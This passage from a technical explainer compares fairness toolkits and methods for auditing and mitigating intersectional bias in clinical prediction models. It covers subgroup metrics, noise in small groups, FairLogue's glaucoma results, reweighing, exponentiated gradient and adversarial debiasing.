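AIF360's newer, scikit-learn-style functions remove this difficulty. One of them, `intersection`, calculates any metric for every subgroup. AIF360's `one_vs_rest` function compares each subgroup with everyone else, which can make a gap look smaller. In the invented example, it compares the 50% rate for Black women with an average of 77% for the other three subgroups, so the gap is 27 points instead of 40. The sign is also easy to misread, because the function treats the named subgroup as privileged.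 A positive difference means that the named subgroup has the lower rate.

TensorFlow's guide to Fairness Indicators shows how to combine two features in one slice, using fur colour and height as placeholders. The analyst lists each combination of columns to check. The template on TensorFlow's overview page groups by only one column and turns off confidence intervals.

The grouping function in Aequitas "creates univariate groups", according to its API documentation, meaning it groups people by one column at a time. Version 1.0.0 accepts any number of sensitive columns but also reports on each one separately, according to its README. An analyst can get around this by joining race and sex into a single column with values such as "Black female", a method that Wang and colleagues describe for fairness algorithms in general. Aequitas then treats each combination as an ordinary group. By default,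 it uses the largest subgroup as the reference group for comparisons, though that subgroup may not be the best served.

Souligne and Subbian's argument is stronger as a claim about how analysts use the toolkits than about what the toolkits can do. Most participants in the study by Deng and colleagues copied the toolkits' example code, and an analyst who copies an example with one protected attribute will measure fairness for only one attribute.

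### Turning many subgroups into one number

Two groups have one gap between them, but four subgroups have six pairwise gaps and twelve have 66. An analyst who wants a single score has to decide how to combine them. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) found that work on intersectional fairness mostly uses the worst gap, often without considering alternatives. They showed that combining the gaps differently can change which of two models looks fairer.

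The choice between the worst gap and the average gap can change which model looks fairer. Suppose one model has TPRs of 90%, 90%, 90% and 60% in four subgroups, and another has 90%, 90%, 65% and 65%. The second looks fairer by its worst gap (25 points against 30), but the first looks fairer by the average of the six gaps between pairs of subgroups (15 points against about 17). Monnier and colleagues suggest that minimising the worst gap may be desirable in health care. That seems right for a hospital that wants no subgroup left far behind, but the worst gap doesn't show how many subgroups are affected, so it is best to publish the table of rates too.

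Differential fairness is a worst-case measure designed for intersectional subgroups. James Foulds and colleagues proposed it in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). For every possible prediction $y$ and every pair of subgroups $s_i$ and $s_j$, it requires

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=s_i)}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=s_j)} \le e^{\epsilon}.$$

The score is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which this holds. A score of 0 means that every subgroup has the same selection rate, and higher scores mean larger relative gaps between subgroups. The measure extends the 80% rule to combinations of attributes and replaces the fixed threshold with a sliding scale, on which a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.22. A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), notes that a guarantee for the full set of subgroups also covers every smaller set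 of the attributes, such as race alone. This again follows because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates.

When AIF360's version of differential fairness is given predictions, it ignores the recorded outcomes. Like demographic parity, it then compares how often the model flags each group, so it can miss a gap in error rates. To measure gaps in missed cases, a hospital could run it on sick patients only. In the first example, the model flags sick patients at rates of 90% and 50%, a ratio of 1.8, and misses them at rates of 10% and 50%, a ratio of 5. The larger ratio determines the score, so $\epsilon$ is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6.

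AIF360 can also subtract the recorded outcomes' score from the model's score to show whether the model widens differences already in the data. This is less useful if the recorded outcomes are biased.

### Searching for badly served subgroups

A hospital that doesn't know which subgroups to worry about can use AIF360's bias scan to search for those whose outcomes differ most from the model's predictions. Because it compares outcomes with predictions, the scan is the closest thing in the four toolkits to a built-in calibration test.

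The default version assumes that the model's odds are wrong by some constant factor $q$ within a subgroup $S$. It finds the value of $q$ that best fits the data and scores the improvement over the original predictions:

$$\text{score}(S) = \max_q \left[ \log(q)\sum_{i \in S} y_i - \sum_{i \in S}\log(1 - p_i + q\,p_i) \right].$$

Here $p_i$ is patient $i$'s predicted probability of the outcome, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred. Suppose a subgroup has 100 patients, each with a predicted risk of 20%, and 30 of them fall ill. The best-fitting $q$ is 1.71 and the score is 2.8. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the score would be 28, because the larger sample is much stronger evidence of a real problem.

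The scan can combine values within a column as well as across columns, for example "women over 65 who are Black or Asian". With five categories of race, two of sex and four of age, there are 31 × 3 × 15 = 1,395 possible subgroups. In a search this large, some subgroups will look badly served by chance, even though a shortcut lets the scan avoid scoring every one.

Kearns and colleagues criticised the original version of this method, by Zhang and Neill, because if every subset of people counts as a subgroup, any imperfect model is unfair to the subset it got wrong. A sensible precaution is to search for a subgroup in one half of the data and test it in the other half.

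Kearns and colleagues proposed limiting the search for unfairness to subgroups with a simple definition, such as people above a cut-off on a weighted sum of the protected attributes. They proved that this kind of audit is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms handled it well enough in a test with 18 protected attributes from a data set on communities and crime. AIF360 includes a version of the audit.

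Their method also gives larger subgroups more weight. If the weight is the subgroup's share of the population, a 30-point gap affecting 2% of patients scores 0.006, while a 2-point gap affecting half of them scores 0.01. Wang and colleagues object that this plays down the small groups that intersectional analysis should arguably focus on. The weighting guards against false alarms, but a hospital could use confidence intervals for that without making a serious problem look minor because it affects few people.

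### What FairLogue found

Souligne and Subbian tested FairLogue on a model that predicts whether patients will need glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. The data came from All of Us, a US research programme that recruits many people from groups under-represented in medical research. Of the 3,880 participants in the cohort, 726 (18.7%) had the surgery. The model, a logistic regression with 56 predictors, performed moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.709 and an accuracy of 65%.

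FairLogue's first component calculates the usual fairness metrics for each attribute and for each combination. It gave these results in the test data:

| Group | Test patients | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 300 | 69% | 40% |
| White | 485 | 61% | 30% |
| Female | 433 | 72% | 33% |
| Male | 402 | 56% | 34% |
| Black female | 170 | 66% | 39% |
| Black male | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| White female | 238 | 78% | 28% |
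| White male | 247 | 45% | 32% |

| Widest gap | By race | By gender | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

An analyst would conclude that the model missed slightly more White patients who needed surgery if they looked only at race, and more men if they looked only at gender. Both conclusions would be partly wrong, because the low TPR was specific to White men. White women had the highest TPR of the four subgroups, and Black men had the second highest. This shows why the subgroup table is useful and why an analyst shouldn't assume in advance which subgroup will do worst.

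Souligne and Subbian present the larger subgroup gaps as evidence that single-attribute analysis can underestimate disparities. Because group figures are averages of subgroup figures, the subgroup gap will always be at least as large, so finding a larger one is not informative by itself. The 0.33 gap would also have to be larger than chance would produce.

### How much of a gap is noise?

A TPR depends only on the patients who had the outcome, so the test groups are effectively much smaller than they look. As an illustration, suppose that 18.7% of each subgroup had surgery, as in the full cohort. There would then be about 45 such patients among the White women and 46 among the White men. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of

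$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{45} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{46}} \approx 0.19,$$

so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.52. Even this is too optimistic, because it ignores the fact that these two subgroups were picked out as the most different of six possible pairs.

The 18.7% is an assumption. The female and male test groups total 835 people, but the test set was supposed to be a fifth of the cohort, which would be 776. Souligne and Subbian upsampled the data by adding copies of under-represented cases, and they may have done so before setting the test data aside. If so, the share with surgery could be higher, but the copied patients would add no new information.

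Noise makes the widest gap uncertain and also tends to make it too large, because the analyst picks the highest and lowest rates, which are often the ones chance has pushed furthest apart. Suppose a model catches 70% of sick patients in every subgroup, and the test data contain 180 sick patients, divided equally among the subgroups. The true gap is zero, and the table gives the approximate average of the widest measured gap.

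| Number of subgroups | Sick patients in each | Average widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 5 points |
| 4 | 45 | 14 points |
| 12 | 15 | 39 points |

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed mathematically and in simulations that the common summary measures, including the highest-minus-lowest difference that Fairlearn uses, are too high on average. They also found that bootstrap intervals can miss the true value far more often than they should, because each random resample adds its own noise, which pushes the summary up further.

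They proposed measuring the variance of the rates across subgroups instead, because its bias has a simple formula:

$$\text{expected variance of the measured rates} = \text{variance of the true rates} + \text{average sampling variance}.$$

An analyst can estimate the last term and subtract it, then make a second correction when bootstrapping. Lum and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data, a common benchmark in which some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people. The usual measures showed statistically significant disparities, but the corrected measure did not.

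Under the same assumption about surgery rates, the first correction reduces the standard deviation of the four TPRs in the FairLogue results from about 14 percentage points to 12. Noise therefore explains part of the spread, but probably not most of it.

### What FairLogue's permutation test can show

Souligne and Subbian used a different check for chance, with more reassuring results. FairLogue keeps the trained model fixed and shuffles the combined race and gender labels among the patients, so any gap between subgroups after shuffling must be due to chance. They repeated the shuffle 200 times and compared the real gaps with those found after shuffling.

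The result is an "unfairness value", or u-value, which comes from Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*. If $D$ is the real value of a summary, such as the widest gap, and $D^*_j$ is its value after shuffle $j$, then over $P$ shuffles

$$u(\delta) = \frac{\text{number of shuffles in which } D - D^*_j > \delta}{P}.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is the amount of unfairness the user will accept. A low u-value is evidence of fairness, unlike a low p-value in an ordinary test for unfairness. Wastvedt and colleagues chose this design to treat a model as unfair unless the data show otherwise. In an ordinary test, an unfair model can look fair simply because the sample is too small to detect the problem.

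With a tolerance of 0.1, FairLogue's u-values were close to zero for the average gap, the widest gap and the variance. Souligne and Subbian concluded that the disparities were consistent with chance, given the patients' other characteristics.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The u-value would still be zero if the real gap were 0.09 wider than the gap in every shuffle. So the test can rule out a gap much wider than chance would produce, but not one that is moderately wider.

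The FairLogue test also recalculates error rates from outcome probabilities that a second model estimates from the patients' records, rather than using the TPR gap of 0.33 directly. If those records reflect unequal care, adjusting for them can remove some of the disparity that the hospital wants to find.

Souligne and Subbian warn that when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, u-values tend towards zero whatever the model does, so a low value is not evidence of fairness. They recommend reading u-values alongside the plain error rates. Here, the plain rates suggest a problem for White men that is worth checking in a larger sample.

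### When the prediction changes the outcome

Wastvedt and colleagues developed their framework for a different problem, which affects all four toolkits. If a hospital's model flags a patient, a nurse provides extra care and the patient stays well, the prediction counts as a false alarm, even though it may have been right. If one group gets more treatment than another, or benefits more from it, the comparison between groups will be wrong.

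Their solution is to measure errors against $Y^0$, the outcome a patient would have had without treatment. For a flag $S$ and a subgroup $a$, the counterfactual error rates are

$$\text{cFPR} = P(S=1 \mid Y^0=0, A=a), \qquad \text{cFNR} = P(S=0 \mid Y^0=1, A=a).$$

Nobody can observe $Y^0$ for treated patients, so the method uses similar untreated patients to represent them. It estimates each patient's probability of treatment, $\pi_i$, from their records and gives each untreated patient a weight of $1/(1-\pi_i)$. An untreated patient who had a 75% chance of treatment counts as four people, because about three similar patients were treated for each one who was not.

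The weights are right only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. The method also needs untreated patients of every kind. If a hospital treats everyone the model flags, there are no data on what happens to flagged patients without treatment.

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a COVID-19 model that a health system in the US Midwest had used to help decide which patients to transfer to its dedicated COVID-19 hospitals. They evaluated it on 3,519 patients, grouped by race (White, Black or other) and age (under 55, or 55 and over). With a tolerance of 0.1, the average and widest gaps both had large u-values, which indicated unfairness. Most of the difference was between older and younger patients, but the results also differed by race within each age group.

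Even with thousands of patients, some subgroups were too small to give precise estimates. The estimates for younger patients in the "other" race category had very wide intervals, and there were too few younger Black patients to calculate an interval for their false negative rate.

FairLogue includes a Python translation of this method, but the glaucoma study used a modified version with no treatment, in which the hypothetical change is to a patient's race and gender. Wastvedt and colleagues had avoided this, arguing that the assumptions are hard to justify for socially constructed characteristics. Souligne and Subbian accept that their u-values are diagnostics of the model, not causal effects.

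### Dealing with small subgroups

The simplest safeguard is to show how many people each rate is based on. Fairlearn's guide strongly recommends adding a count to any intersectional analysis. Its example divides 18 people into six subgroups, and one subgroup of only two people has a TPR of 0% while another of the same size has a TPR of 100%. It is better to count only the sick patients in a subgroup for a TPR, and only the well patients for an FPR, than to count everyone.

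The next step is to compute a confidence interval for each subgroup's rate, which Fairness Indicators and Fairlearn can do by bootstrapping if the analyst turns the option on. These intervals avoid much of the upward bias that affects the widest gap between subgroups, but they can still fail in very small groups. If the model caught all five sick patients in a subgroup, every resample of those five will also have a TPR of 100%, so the interval will have no width.

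A minimum group size keeps the most unreliable numbers out of the results. FairLogue excluded subgroups with fewer than 20 people, and Aequitas can hide groups below a chosen share of the data in its charts. Lum and colleagues warn that such rules can further marginalise already marginalised people. A hospital should at least list the excluded subgroups and say that it has too little data to judge how well the model works for them.

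Smoothing moderates extreme rates without excluding anyone. AIF360's differential fairness function does this by adding imaginary patients to each subgroup, by default just one, who counts as half flagged and half not. If the model flags none of four patients, the smoothed rate is 0.5 / 5, or 10%, which avoids a ratio with zero in it. In a subgroup of 400, the effect is negligible. However, this method pulls every rate towards 50%, which makes little sense if the model flags only a few percent of patients. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* uses more sophisticated models to estimate rates from sparse data, but they require more statistical expertise.

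None of these methods can replace missing data. A hospital needs about 160 patients with the outcome in each of two subgroups to measure the TPR gap between them to within 10 percentage points, if the TPRs are around 70%. If 18.7% of patients have the outcome, the hospital needs about 860 patients per subgroup, several times as many as in FairLogue's test set. A single hospital may have to combine several years of records, or share results with other hospitals, to learn much about its smaller subgroups.

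## How do the methods that change the data or the training work?

A hospital that has found a gap and judged it real can try to shrink it with a mitigation method. Pre-processing methods change the training data and in-processing methods change the training itself, so the hospital has to retrain its model to use either.

| Toolkit | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
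| AIF360 | Reweighing; disparate impact remover; learned fair representations; optimized pre-processing | Exponentiated gradient; grid search; adversarial debiasing; prejudice remover; meta fair classifier; GerryFair | Equalized odds; calibrated equalized odds; reject option classification; deterministic reranking |
| Fairlearn | CorrelationRemover; PrototypeRepresentationLearner (learned fair representations) | Exponentiated gradient; grid search; adversarial classifier and regressor | ThresholdOptimizer |
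| Aequitas | Data repairer; label flipping; prevalence sampling; massaging; correlation suppression; feature importance suppression | FairGBM; Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient and grid search | Group threshold; balanced group threshold |
| Fairness Indicators | None | None (MinDiff and counterfactual logit pairing are in a companion library) | None |

The AIF360 row follows AIF360's *Algorithms* page but leaves out ARTClassifier, which only connects outside classifiers to the toolkit. That leaves 14 methods, one fewer than on the project's code page. Most of the Fairlearn row comes from Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, which cautions that reducing a fairness metric towards zero does not make the results fair.

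Jesus and colleagues counted 15 methods in Aequitas Flow without listing them, but the README for the same version lists ten. The count of 15 may include ordinary learning algorithms, which the package handles much like in-processing methods.

Aequitas Flow can also compare the methods. The analyst supplies a dataset and chooses how many models to train per method, from one to 100, and the search tool Optuna tries different settings. The package then plots every model by fairness and performance and marks the ones that no other model beats on both. With hundreds of models, some will look good by luck, so the hospital should check its final choice on patients it did not use for the comparison.

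Fairness Indicators only measures fairness. Google released a separate library for mitigation, TensorFlow Model Remediation, in 2020. Its two methods are MinDiff and counterfactual logit pairing. Counterfactual logit pairing penalises a model if its score changes when an identity term in the input is swapped.

### Changing the training data

| Method | Metric it targets | Models it works with | Needs a new patient's group? |
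|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Demographic parity | Any that accept weighted records | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Demographic parity | Any | Yes |
| Learned fair representations | Demographic parity | Any, or its own built-in classifier | Not in Fairlearn |
| CorrelationRemover | None directly; closest to demographic parity | Linear models, mainly | Yes |

The last column matters because a hospital may not know a new patient's race, or may not want a risk score to depend on it.

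The tutorial *Fairness-Aware Classification* notes that pre-processing methods usually aim for demographic parity instead of equalized odds, and leaves the reason as an exercise. One answer is that the training data already show how often each group has the outcome, but there are no error rates to measure until someone has trained a model. If an illness really is more common in one group, demographic parity is the wrong goal for the hospital, so these methods make most sense when the hospital distrusts its own records.

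#### Reweighing

Reweighing makes some training records count more than others. Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 past patients. Group A has 600 patients, of whom 300 fell ill, and group B has 400, of whom 100 fell ill. Each record's weight depends on the patient's group $a$ and outcome $y$:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{n_a \, n_y}{n \, n_{a,y}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $n_a$ the number in group $a$, $n_y$ the number with outcome $y$, and $n_{a,y}$ the number in group $a$ with outcome $y$. The weight is the number of patients expected in group $a$ with outcome $y$ if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

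| Patients | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Group A, well | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Group B, ill | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Group B, well | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

The weighted illness rate is now 40% in both groups, and no record has changed. If the original rates of 50% and 25% were correct, a model trained on the weighted data will tend to underestimate the risk in group A and overestimate it in group B. If group B's rate was low because doctors missed cases, the weights adjust it in the right direction, but they can't identify which of the 300 "well" patients were ill. They only make diagnosed patients count for more, and those patients may differ from the ones whose illness was missed.

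Equal weighted rates don't guarantee equal selection rates either. Suppose group B's records are so sparse that the model can't tell its patients apart and gives all of them a 40% risk. With a cut-off of 50%, the model will flag nobody in group B, however many it flags in group A. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) makes the related criticism that pre-processing tries to produce one dataset that suits every learning algorithm, and that the resulting models often remain substantially unfair. The paper argues for a rival method, but the sparse-records example shows how such unfairness can occur.

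Weighting can also give a few people too much influence when a group is small. If only 10 patients in group B had fallen ill, each would have a weight of 12.4, and the model would learn heavily from their peculiarities.

Several related methods also even out the illness rates between groups. Massaging, which is in Aequitas, flips the labels of selected patients. In this example it would change 60 patients in group B from well to ill and 60 in group A from ill to well, which also gives 40% in each group. A hospital might reasonably hesitate to train a model on outcomes it knows to be false. Prevalence sampling copies or drops records instead of changing labels. FairBalance, in a separate Python package called skfair, gives ill and well patients equal total weight within each group. That makes both weighted rates 50%, so the predicted risks would be far too high for a rare illness.

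#### The disparate impact remover

The disparate impact remover changes the columns that a model learns from, but not the outcomes. It adjusts each numerical column so that the values have the same distribution in every group. Bellamy and colleagues note that it keeps the order of patients within each group.

Suppose one column records each patient's earlier hospital visits. The patient who ranks above 75% of group A has had eight visits, and the patient with the same rank in group B has had four. Full repair gives both patients the same number, from four to eight. The analyst can set the amount of repair from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair).

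Whether repairing a column helps depends on why it differs between the groups. If group B's patients visited less often because they lived far from a clinic, the repaired visit counts may be a better guide to their health. If the column is age and group B is older, the repair hides a risk factor. The method treats both columns alike, so someone with clinical knowledge has to choose which ones to repair.

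It can also fail because it repairs one column at a time. For example, high blood pressure and high blood sugar might often occur together in group A but seldom in group B. After repair, neither column would reveal a patient's group by itself, but the combination still could. The data repairer in Aequitas has the same weakness.

AIF360's version repairs a whole dataset at once and has no function for applying the same repair to a new patient, so a hospital that scores patients as they arrive would have to write that step itself.

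#### Learned fair representations

Learned fair representations replace each patient's record with a short summary meant to keep the useful information and hide the patient's group. AIF360 has included the method since 2018. Fairlearn added it in version 0.13, released in October 2025, as PrototypeRepresentationLearner.

The algorithm invents a few typical patients, called prototypes, and describes each real patient by how close they are to each one. If $d$ measures distance and $v_k$ is prototype $k$, the closeness of patient $i$ to that prototype is

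$$m_{ik} = \frac{e^{-d(x_i, v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x_i, v_j)}}.$$

A patient's values of $m$ add up to 1. The built-in classifier gives each prototype a risk $r_k$ and predicts the patient's risk as $\sum_k m_{ik} r_k$.

Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities: how badly the summaries reproduce the original records, how badly they predict the outcome, and how much the groups differ in average closeness to the prototypes. If that last difference is zero, both groups must have the same average predicted risk, because that average depends only on the average values of $m$.

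Equal average risk is weaker than demographic parity. Suppose two prototypes have risks of 10% and 70%, and both groups have an average closeness of 0.3 to the riskier one. The average predicted risk is then 28% in each group. In group A, 30% of the patients might match the riskier prototype exactly and the rest match the other one, while in group B every patient might have a closeness of 0.3. A cut-off of 50% would then flag 30% of group A and nobody in group B.

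The summaries also lose detail. Fairlearn uses two prototypes by default, which is very few for describing hospital patients. The analyst should also pass the sensitive feature during training, because without it the function still runs but leaves out the fairness term.

#### CorrelationRemover

Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover is easier to follow. It fits a linear regression that predicts each ordinary column from the sensitive columns, subtracts the part that the regression explains, and drops the sensitive columns. For a column $z$ and a sensitive column $s$ with average $\bar{s}$,

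$$z' = z - \alpha\,\hat{\beta}\,(s - \bar{s}),$$

where $\hat{\beta}$ is the regression slope and $\alpha$ sets how much of the link to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

With two groups, this shifts each group's average. If the 600 patients in group A had an average of six earlier visits and the 400 in group B had three, the overall average is 4.8. Full removal subtracts 1.2 visits from everyone in group A and adds 1.8 to everyone in group B. A patient in group A with no earlier visits ends up with −1.2 visits, a value that a model can use but a clinician would find odd.

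Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide shows the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. The method removes all the correlation between a column that marks patients as African American and three other columns, such as time in hospital. The correlations were weak to begin with, so the example shows that the arithmetic works but not that removing them makes a readmission model fairer.

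Fairlearn's developers recommend the method mainly for linear models, because it removes only the linear link. If visits vary widely in group A but hardly at all in group B, the two averages will match after the shift, but an extreme value will still point to group A, and a decision tree can use that. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn* lists a fix to the method's default settings in version 0.12, so it is better to use that version or a later one.

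Two Aequitas methods take the cruder approach of deleting whole columns. Correlation suppression deletes columns closely related to the protected attribute, and feature importance suppression repeatedly deletes the column that best predicts it. Both can remove valuable clinical information along with the proxy for race or sex.

AIF360's optimized pre-processing makes the smallest edits it can. It randomly changes some columns and outcomes, within limits on how much any one person's record and the data as a whole may change. AIF360's guidance material, which Edwin Wenink quotes in his notes on the toolkit, lists this method and the disparate impact remover as possible choices when users need to see how the data have changed. Optimized pre-processing requires an extra optimisation package, CVXPY.

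### Changing the training

| Method | Metric it targets | Models it works with | Needs a new patient's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal FPRs, equalized odds or equal error rates | Any that accept weighted records | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | Demographic parity or equalized odds | Neural networks | No |
| Prejudice remover | Demographic parity | Logistic regression | Yes |
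| FairGBM | Equal TPRs, equal FPRs or both | Boosted decision trees | No |
| MinDiff | Equal TPRs or equal FPRs | TensorFlow neural networks | No |

These methods can target the gap in error rates between groups, so they better suit the hospital's usual goal of catching the same share of sick patients in each group. Exponentiated gradient and FairGBM limit the gap, while the other three add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises.

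#### Exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues designed this method to work with almost any learning algorithm. It never changes the algorithm. It trains it repeatedly on differently weighted data and then combines the results:

1. The analyst picks a fairness metric and a tolerance. For equal opportunity, each group's TPR must stay within that tolerance of the overall TPR. With two groups, this gives four inequalities, because each group's rate can be too high or too low.
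2. Each inequality gets a multiplier, which acts as a price for breaking it.
3. The learning algorithm trains a model on data weighted to reflect those prices.
4. The method measures how far the model breaks each inequality and raises the price of the ones it breaks. The prices depend exponentially on the violations added up so far, hence the name.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until neither better prices nor a better model would change the result by more than a small amount.

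In symbols, the method looks for a balance between the model $Q$, which tries to make the following expression small, and the multipliers $\lambda_k$, which try to make it large:

$$L(Q, \lambda) = \text{error}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k \left(\text{violation}_k(Q) - \text{tolerance}_k\right).$$

The 1,000 patients from the reweighing example show how a price becomes a weight. Suppose the model catches too few of the sick in group B, and the multiplier on that inequality has reached 0.04. Each of the 400 ill patients makes up 1/400 of the overall TPR, and each of the 100 in group B also makes up 1/100 of that group's TPR. Measured in numbers of errors, flagging an ill patient now has an extra cost of

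$$0.04 \times 1000 \times \tfrac{1}{400} = 0.1 \text{ in group A}, \qquad 0.04 \times 1000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{400} - \tfrac{1}{100}\right) = -0.3 \text{ in group B}.$$

Missing an ill patient still counts as one error, so the next model trains with a weight of 0.9 on ill patients in group A, 1.3 on ill patients in group B and 1 on everyone who stayed well.

The weight for group A falls because catching more of its patients raises the overall rate that group B has to match. If the multiplier reached 0.5, flagging an ill patient in group A would count as 1.25 errors, more than missing that patient would, so the method would relabel those patients as well. This can lead to levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The hospital should compare each group's TPR before and after mitigation to see whether group B gained or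 group A lost.

The result is a randomized mix of the models from all the rounds. Suppose one model catches 80% of the sick in group A and 60% in group B, and another catches 70% and 80%. Using the second model for a random two-thirds of patients gives both groups a TPR of about 73%. Mixing can give a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than any single model, but the same patient can be flagged on one run and not on the next. Fairlearn gives access to the underlying probabilities, so a hospital could store one random draw per patient and reuse it. Two patients with identical records could still get different results, which would be hard to explain to them.

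Grid search avoids this problem by training one model for each of a range of multipliers and keeping the model with the best trade-off. It is practical only when there are few inequalities, because the number of combinations to try grows quickly.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that exponentiated gradient finds the most accurate mix that meets the fairness requirement, up to small errors. The proof assumes that the learning algorithm solves each weighted problem well. The method also has several limits:

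- It can't enforce calibration or equal positive predictive values. Its mathematics requires the set of patients behind each rate to be fixed in advance, and the set of flagged patients changes with every model.
- The tolerance applies to the distance between each group and the overall rate. As Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide explains, two groups can therefore differ by up to twice the tolerance, so an analyst who wants a gap of at most 2 points should enter 0.01.
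- It handles yes-or-no outcomes and, with a different kind of limit, predicted quantities. Fairlearn's version does not support outcomes with three or more categories.
- It can reduce accuracy a great deal, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page warns that practitioners can't always see the trade-off clearly.

The method can also fail when the model is very flexible. A model that memorises its training patients identifies every sick patient in both groups, so it already meets the requirement and the method has nothing to correct. The gap between the groups can then reappear with new patients.

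AIF360's version of exponentiated gradient reduction is a wrapper around Fairlearn's code, according to the notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*. Aequitas also uses Fairlearn's models, so getting the same answer from all three toolkits is not independent confirmation.

#### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two neural networks against each other. The predictor estimates each patient's risk, and the adversary predicts the patient's group from that estimate. If the adversary does no better than chance, the predictions contain no information about the group that it can detect, which is the goal for demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the predictions help it only if they differ between groups among patients with the same outcome.

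At each step, the predictor's weights $W$ move against the direction

$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A,$$

where $L_P$ and $L_A$ are the errors of the predictor and the adversary. The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second removes any part of that change that would affect the adversary's error, and the third actively makes the adversary worse. The analyst sets the strength $\alpha$. Fairlearn lets the user choose between the two fairness metrics, while AIF360's version has no setting for this.

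The two networks are hard to train together. The predictor may give nearly everyone the same answer, which defeats the adversary but is useless. The adversary may also become so good that the predictor stops learning from it. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide illustrates the problem with US census data on income. With simple settings, the network gave the positive label to 98% of women and 48% of men, even though it was trained to equalize selection rates. Tuning narrowed the gap, to 74% of women and 87% of men. Overall accuracy rose from about 78% to 80%, but it fell by 8 points for women and rose by 7 for men.

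The tuned example monitors the test data during training, so its results may look slightly better than they should. Its network also ends with a sigmoid function, which the developers advise against in the same guide. If even their own example departs from their advice, a hospital without neural network specialists will probably have trouble.

The *Fairness-Aware Classification* tutorial applied an untuned version to the COMPAS data, with equalized odds as the goal. It compared this version with ordinary logistic regression on defendants not used to train either model.

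| | Logistic regression | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 63% |
| FPR, Black defendants | 28% | 40% |
| FPR, white defendants | 15% | 25% |
| FNR, Black defendants | 40% | 37% |
| FNR, white defendants | 63% | 51% |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The headline gap fell by about a third, but only because the gap in false negative rates shrank. The gap in false positive rates grew from 12 points to 15, and both groups had many more false positives. A false positive in this setting could mean waiting for trial in jail, so the model with the smaller headline gap would probably have done more harm.

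#### The prejudice remover

The prejudice remover is an older method that adds a penalty to logistic regression. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats it and adversarial debiasing as versions of the same idea, a total of the form $L_P + c\,L_A$, in which $c$ sets the weight of the fairness term. The prejudice remover replaces the adversary with a formula, the mutual information between the prediction and the group:

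$$\text{PI} = \sum_{\hat{y},\,a} P(\hat{y}, a) \ln \frac{P(\hat{y}, a)}{P(\hat{y})\,P(a)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the model flags every group at the same rate. For two equally large groups with selection rates of 24% and 15%, it is about 0.0065. Halving the gap cuts the penalty by about three-quarters, so further narrowing lowers it by less and less. Raising $c$ helps but does not guarantee a gap below any particular size, and the analyst has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

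The original method fits a separate set of coefficients for each group, so using it on a new patient requires knowing the patient's group. It also doesn't account for whether the flags are correct.

#### FairGBM

Many hospital risk scores use boosted decision trees, which combine hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Neural network methods such as adversarial debiasing don't work directly on boosted trees. Feedzai's FairGBM adds fairness limits to LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees.

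It uses multipliers much as exponentiated gradient does, but updates them after each tree instead of after each complete model. It therefore needs only one training run and produces a single model that gives the same patient the same score every time.

Boosting relies on calculating how a small change in a score would affect the quantity being optimised. This doesn't work for the FPR, which stays the same until some patient's score crosses the cut-off, so FairGBM uses a smooth approximation of the FPR when it builds the trees. A model can do well on the approximation and still have a gap in the actual rates, so the analyst has to check them afterwards. Feedzai describes the method as lightweight and its performance on tables of records as state of the art, but this is weak evidence because Feedzai developed FairGBM.

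The Aequitas README also shows how to combine methods from all three stages. Its example balances the training sample, trains FairGBM on it and then adjusts the cut-off for each group.

#### MinDiff

MinDiff compares whole distributions of scores. To equalise false positive rates, the analyst prepares two extra sets of training data, one of healthy patients from group A and one of healthy patients from group B. Training then adds a penalty that grows as the model's score distributions for the two sets move apart. To equalise true positive rates, the analyst uses sick patients instead.

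The usual penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the scores of two random patients from the first set, $t$ and $t'$ the scores of two from the second, and $k$ a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

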